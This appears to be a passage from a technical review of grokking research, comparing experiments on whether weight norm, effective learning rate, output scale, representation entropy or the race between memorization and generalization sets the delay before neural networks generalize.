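In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) point out that such measurements fit two opposite explanations. A smaller norm may allow the network to generalize, or the network may find a general solution for some other reason, after which weight decay can shrink the weights without harming accuracy.

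The effective learning rate makes the two harder to tell apart. Suppose that doubling all the weights leaves a network's output unchanged, as is roughly true of weights that feed into a normalization layer. The loss then changes half as fast with each weight, so gradient descent takes half-sized steps on weights that are twice as large, and their direction changes only a quarter as much. Adam makes up for the smaller gradient but not for the larger weights. The effective learning rate is therefore

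$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\ \text{ for Adam}$$

where η is the learning rate and θ the weights. A falling norm speeds up learning in this sense even if small weights have no other advantage.

A clean experiment would change the weight norm while keeping the starting weights, the training examples and the effective learning rate the same. It would also have to keep the logits the same size, since they usually grow with the weights. The experiments so far control only some of these.

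### Holding the norm at a chosen value

Once their network had memorized its training data, Truong and colleagues multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step to hold the total norm at ρ times its critical value. Every condition used the same starting weights and training examples, and they did not reset Adam's running averages. The table gives the median number of steps to grok at four norms and four learning rates, with 16 runs in each cell.

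| ρ | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

A finer sweep at nine norms between ρ = 0.85 and 1.25 gave the law

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{7.64\,\rho}$$

so raising the norm by a tenth of its critical value roughly doubles the time to grok. At the lowest learning rate, no run at ρ = 1.30 grokked before step 20,000, and an experiment that stopped there would have suggested that a high norm prevents grokking altogether.

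Weight decay has almost no effect in these runs, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor and the rescaling immediately undoes this. The networks therefore grok without any sustained pull toward smaller weights, and the rows differ in the norm itself.

The controls rule out some simpler explanations. Rescaling at ρ = 1.00 caused no appreciable delay, so repeated rescaling does not by itself slow the network down. Rescaling only once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the critical norm, left the time to grok within about 15% of an ordinary run's, because the norm soon drifted back. Each layer's share of the norm changed about as much as in ordinary training, so the procedure did not freeze the balance between layers.

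One of the paper's arguments is weaker. Truong and colleagues accept that stronger regularization alone could explain the speedup at low norms, since ordinary runs with more weight decay also combine low norm with fast grokking. They argue that the slow runs at high norms are different because no weight decay setting reaches those norms. But they checked this only for λ of 1 or more. In their own measurements, networks trained with λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm as networks held at ρ = 1.15. Testing the argument requires comparing how long these two groups took to grok.

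The exponential form is also uncertain, because the largest norm is only about one and a half times the smallest. At ρ = 1.30 the delay was about 30% shorter than the exponential predicts. For the four medians at η = 0.001, a power law with an exponent of about 7 fits slightly better. When extrapolated to twice the critical norm, the exponential would multiply the time by about 2,000 and the power law by about 130.

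The pattern holds in some other networks but not all. A single exponent of about 7.5 fits well across moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71 once each norm is divided by its own critical value. In a one-layer attention model without LayerNorm, the exponent was about twice as large, and the median time rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 73,966 at ρ = 1.15.

Adding LayerNorm largely removed the effect. The total norm at grokking then varied with the amount of data, and holding any one group of weights at a higher norm at most doubled the delay. Only the norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm and sets the size of the logits, still had a consistent value at grokking. On sparse parity, holding the norm high gave the same delays as weak weight decay. The norm therefore seems to set the delay when it also sets the size of the network's outputs.

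### Is the effective learning rate responsible?

Lyle and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reach a different conclusion from a similar experiment. They trained a transformer with one attention block on addition modulo 117, using 20% of the pairs and up to a million steps. They varied the learning rate and weight decay, letting the norm change freely in some runs and periodically rescaling the weights to their original norm in others.

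The networks generalized quickly and consistently across runs when rescaling was used. Without it, they needed strong weight decay to do so, and the learning rate mattered more than weight decay. Rescaling also made the strength of weight decay much less important, as we would expect if rescaling undoes most of the shrinkage that weight decay causes. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the effective learning rate, rather than the norm alone, is responsible for grokking.

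This experiment can't separate the two because the network had no normalization layers, so keeping the norm from growing also kept the logits from growing. *Omnigrok*'s fixed-norm run and the ⊥Grad optimizer have the same ambiguity. Truong and colleagues' law also predicts fast grokking if the original norm was low compared with the critical norm.

Both explanations predict that large weights slow generalization, that weight decay speeds it up, and that weight decay loses most of its influence once something else fixes the norm. They differ on what happens when the norm and the learning rate rise together. If only the effective learning rate mattered, raising the learning rate enough would cancel the effect of a larger norm.

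In the table above, raising the norm ρ from 0.85 to 1.30 and the learning rate η from 0.001 to 0.008 makes the effective learning rate about five times as high, yet the network takes 11 times as long to grok. At a fixed norm, an eightfold increase in the learning rate shortens the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. The effective learning rate can therefore explain only a small part of the norm's effect in this network.

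The size of the outputs is a better candidate for what sets the delay. The network has three weight matrices in a row, so a norm 1.5 times as large can make the logits about 3.6 times as large. An experiment by Kumar and colleagues also supports this explanation. The delay disappeared when they changed the output scale of a digit classifier without changing its starting weights.

The evidence that the effective learning rate sets the length of the delay is stronger in normalized networks. Lyle and colleagues kept the weight norm constant in a transformer with normalization layers and trained it at a learning rate too low for grokking. Raising the rate to 0.01 triggered grokking, even when they raised it after several hundred thousand steps, but 0.001 was not enough. The higher rate also changed which hidden units were active, a sign that the network was learning new features.

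But a high effective learning rate was not enough to make the network generalize. When Lyle and colleagues first added normalization and kept rescaling the weights, the network never generalized. The normalization layers made the inputs to the attention block much larger, so attention concentrated too sharply on single positions. An ordinary network can correct this by shrinking some of its attention weights, but the rescaling prevented that. Applying weight decay to the normalization layers' scale parameters solved the problem. Those parameters were still shrinking in the runs where a higher learning rate brought on grokking. If their decay was proportional to the learning rate, as in AdamW, raising the rate also made them shrink faster.

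The two accounts may each be right about a different kind of network. The norm acts mostly through the size of the outputs in networks without normalization, while in networks with it, most weights can affect the timing only through the effective learning rate. Nobody has yet tested this by running both experiments on the same network with and without normalization.

### Different delays at the same norm

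Other experiments try to change the delay while keeping the norm the same. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, then deleted the smallest 60% of its weights. They reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained this sparse network again. Its test accuracy rose at almost the same time as its training accuracy.

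A sparse network has a smaller norm than a full one, so Minegishi and colleagues also scaled down the starting weights of two full networks, one to match the sparse network's Euclidean norm and the other to match its sum of absolute values. Both took much longer to generalize than the sparse network. Sparsity alone does not explain the speed either, because networks that other pruning methods had made equally sparse did no better than the full network.

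This shows that a small starting norm does not explain the fast generalization. It is weaker evidence about the norm during training, because Minegishi and colleagues matched only the starting norms, and Truong and colleagues found that a single rescaling has little lasting effect. The sparse network also had an unusual advantage, because the choice of which weights to keep came from a network that had already solved the task. Training therefore began with part of the solution, as it does when a network starts in the right subspace on permutation tasks.

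Minegishi and colleagues also took a network that had only memorized its training data and used training only to choose which weights to delete, leaving the others unchanged. Average test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs. They take this as evidence that finding a good structure is enough for generalization, but deleting weights also lowers the norm.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* controls the norm throughout training. It shares three authors with the fixed-norm study, but argues that the spectral entropy of the network's internal representation, not the norm, drives delayed generalization. In all ten transformers trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, this entropy fell before the network generalized. The weight norm rose and then levelled off, even with λ = 1.

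To keep the entropy from falling, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's representation into each example at every step. The average time to grok rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps. They then repeated this in 30 runs while rescaling the weights to match the norm of the ordinary runs. Of these, 28 grokked, after 22,664 steps on average. The true delay is somewhat longer because the average leaves out the two runs that had not grokked by step 50,000.

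The norm therefore can't be the only thing that sets the delay. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because the mixing also corrupts the information the network learns from, which could slow learning for other reasons. The paper lists altered gradients and changes in Adam's running averages as possible confounders. It also reports a feed-forward network that never generalized in 80,000 steps, even though its entropy fell far below the usual threshold, so low entropy is not sufficient for generalization.

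### A race between memorizing and generalizing

The delay is the time between memorization and generalization, so it can also change because a network memorizes faster or slower. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the time to memorize and the time to generalize separately. They trained small transformers on half the table for division modulo p and recorded how long each model size took to generalize. To measure memorization alone, they trained the same models on the same number of examples with random labels.

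For a model with N parameters, the average times in epochs were roughly

$$T_{\text{gen}} \approx 8.0\times10^{8}\,p^{-0.45}N^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} \approx 2.9\,e^{15.5f}, \qquad f = \frac{p(p-1)\log_2(p+2)}{2\times 0.785\,N}$$

Here f is the share of the model's storage that the labels would fill, at a measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. With p = 113 and 200,000 parameters, the formulas give about 125 epochs to generalize and 210 to memorize, so the model should learn the rule before it can memorize. With 300,000 parameters, they give about 80 epochs to generalize and 50 to memorize, so the model should memorize first and grok.

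Song and Ye counted a model size as grokking consistently if all ten runs generalized after fitting the training data, even if only one epoch later. Across ten moduli, the size of the smallest such model correlated closely with the size at which the two times cross (rank correlation 0.988), but was typically about 32% smaller. The comparison is partly circular, because the same test-accuracy curves determine both the time to generalize and the delay.

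The formulas also imply that consistent grokking should disappear for large moduli. A larger table needs a larger model to memorize it quickly. As models grow, T_mem levels off at about three epochs, but T_gen keeps falling. Beyond a critical modulus, a model large enough to memorize quickly generalizes even sooner. Song and Ye fitted the formulas to moduli up to 139 and estimated the critical modulus at 167.89, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

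In later runs, the range of model sizes that grokked shrank as the modulus grew, and none grokked consistently at 193, 197 or 199. Five cases beyond the predicted value did grok consistently, at moduli 173, 181 and 191. All five are inside the interval, so they are evidence more of an imprecise estimate than of a wrong idea. Grokking did not disappear completely, since at modulus 197 one model size still had a delay in eight of its ten runs, though only of one or two epochs. These are much milder cases of grokking than those with small training sets.

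Their weight decay experiments test the role of the norm more directly. At modulus 113, the time to generalize was proportional to λ^−0.51, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. If generalization could not happen until the norm shrank, the exponent should be about −1, the value Pracher and colleagues found in their grids.

Normalization may explain the difference. In a simpler network trained on subtraction modulo 97, Song and Ye measured a power of −0.94 without normalization and −0.45 when they normalized every layer. Updates to normalized weights are roughly at right angles to the weights, so they lengthen them, while weight decay shortens them. If u is the length of Adam's update before multiplication by η, the two balance when

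$$\eta^2u^2 = 2\eta\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\eta u}{\lVert\theta\rVert} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

The left side of the second equation is the angle by which the weights turn at each step, so weight decay sets the effective learning rate. If the weights turn steadily toward the general solution, the time to reach it is proportional to 1/√(ηλ), which is close to the measured power. If they turn at random, the time is again proportional to 1/(ηλ). Song and Ye offer steady turning only as a candidate explanation, because they have not shown that the weights reach this balance or turn steadily before the network generalizes.

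### Failures at very small weight decay

If the delay grows as λ shrinks, a network with very little weight decay may need more time than the experiment allows. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, trained transformers with about 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on small addition tables. With λ of 0.1 or 0.3, all 12 runs at each size grokked within 15,000 epochs. With λ of 0.01, 10 of the 12 runs grokked at the smallest size, 8 at the middle size and 1 at the largest.

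Ootani suggests that the failed runs were too short, citing Kim's result that the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), which is about 33,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and η = 0.003. The runs lasted at most about three times that long, since the tables had only around 100 entries and each batch held 16. Slow shrinkage could explain the failures, but 1/(ηλ) is the same for all three sizes, so the larger models would also need to have more to shrink or differ in some other way.

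Softmax collapse would cause failures in the same place. In the equilibrium between Adam and weight decay that Barron and colleagues describe, cutting λ tenfold raises the logit margin by about 2.3 for weights of a given size. At the default ε_Adam and λ = 1, the margin is already slightly past the float32 threshold, and weaker decay raises it further.

Grokking at λ = 0 is also inconclusive. In Song and Ye's weight decay sweep, for at least two of the six moduli, at least one model size grokked in all five runs without weight decay. But these models trained on half the table and used dropout, which is itself a form of regularization and may also keep the training loss from reaching zero.

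A better test would repeat a weight decay sweep with both ordinary cross-entropy and the corrected loss from Barron and colleagues. A good candidate is the sweep on addition modulo 97 that stopped after 15,000 steps. At λ = 0.01, shrinkage alone should take about 120,000 steps, so the new runs should last at least 300,000. They should also use a much smaller ε_Adam and enough numerical precision to support it, as in the experiment proposed for deep networks.

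If missing norm pressure is the problem, networks trained with either loss should grok at about the same late time, which should be proportional to 1/λ. If softmax collapse is the problem, only the networks with the corrected loss should grok, and their delay need not grow as 1/λ. Using the corrected loss would also improve the fixed-norm experiments. A high norm allows large margins, so rounding errors may cause some of the long delays that Truong and colleagues attribute to the norm.
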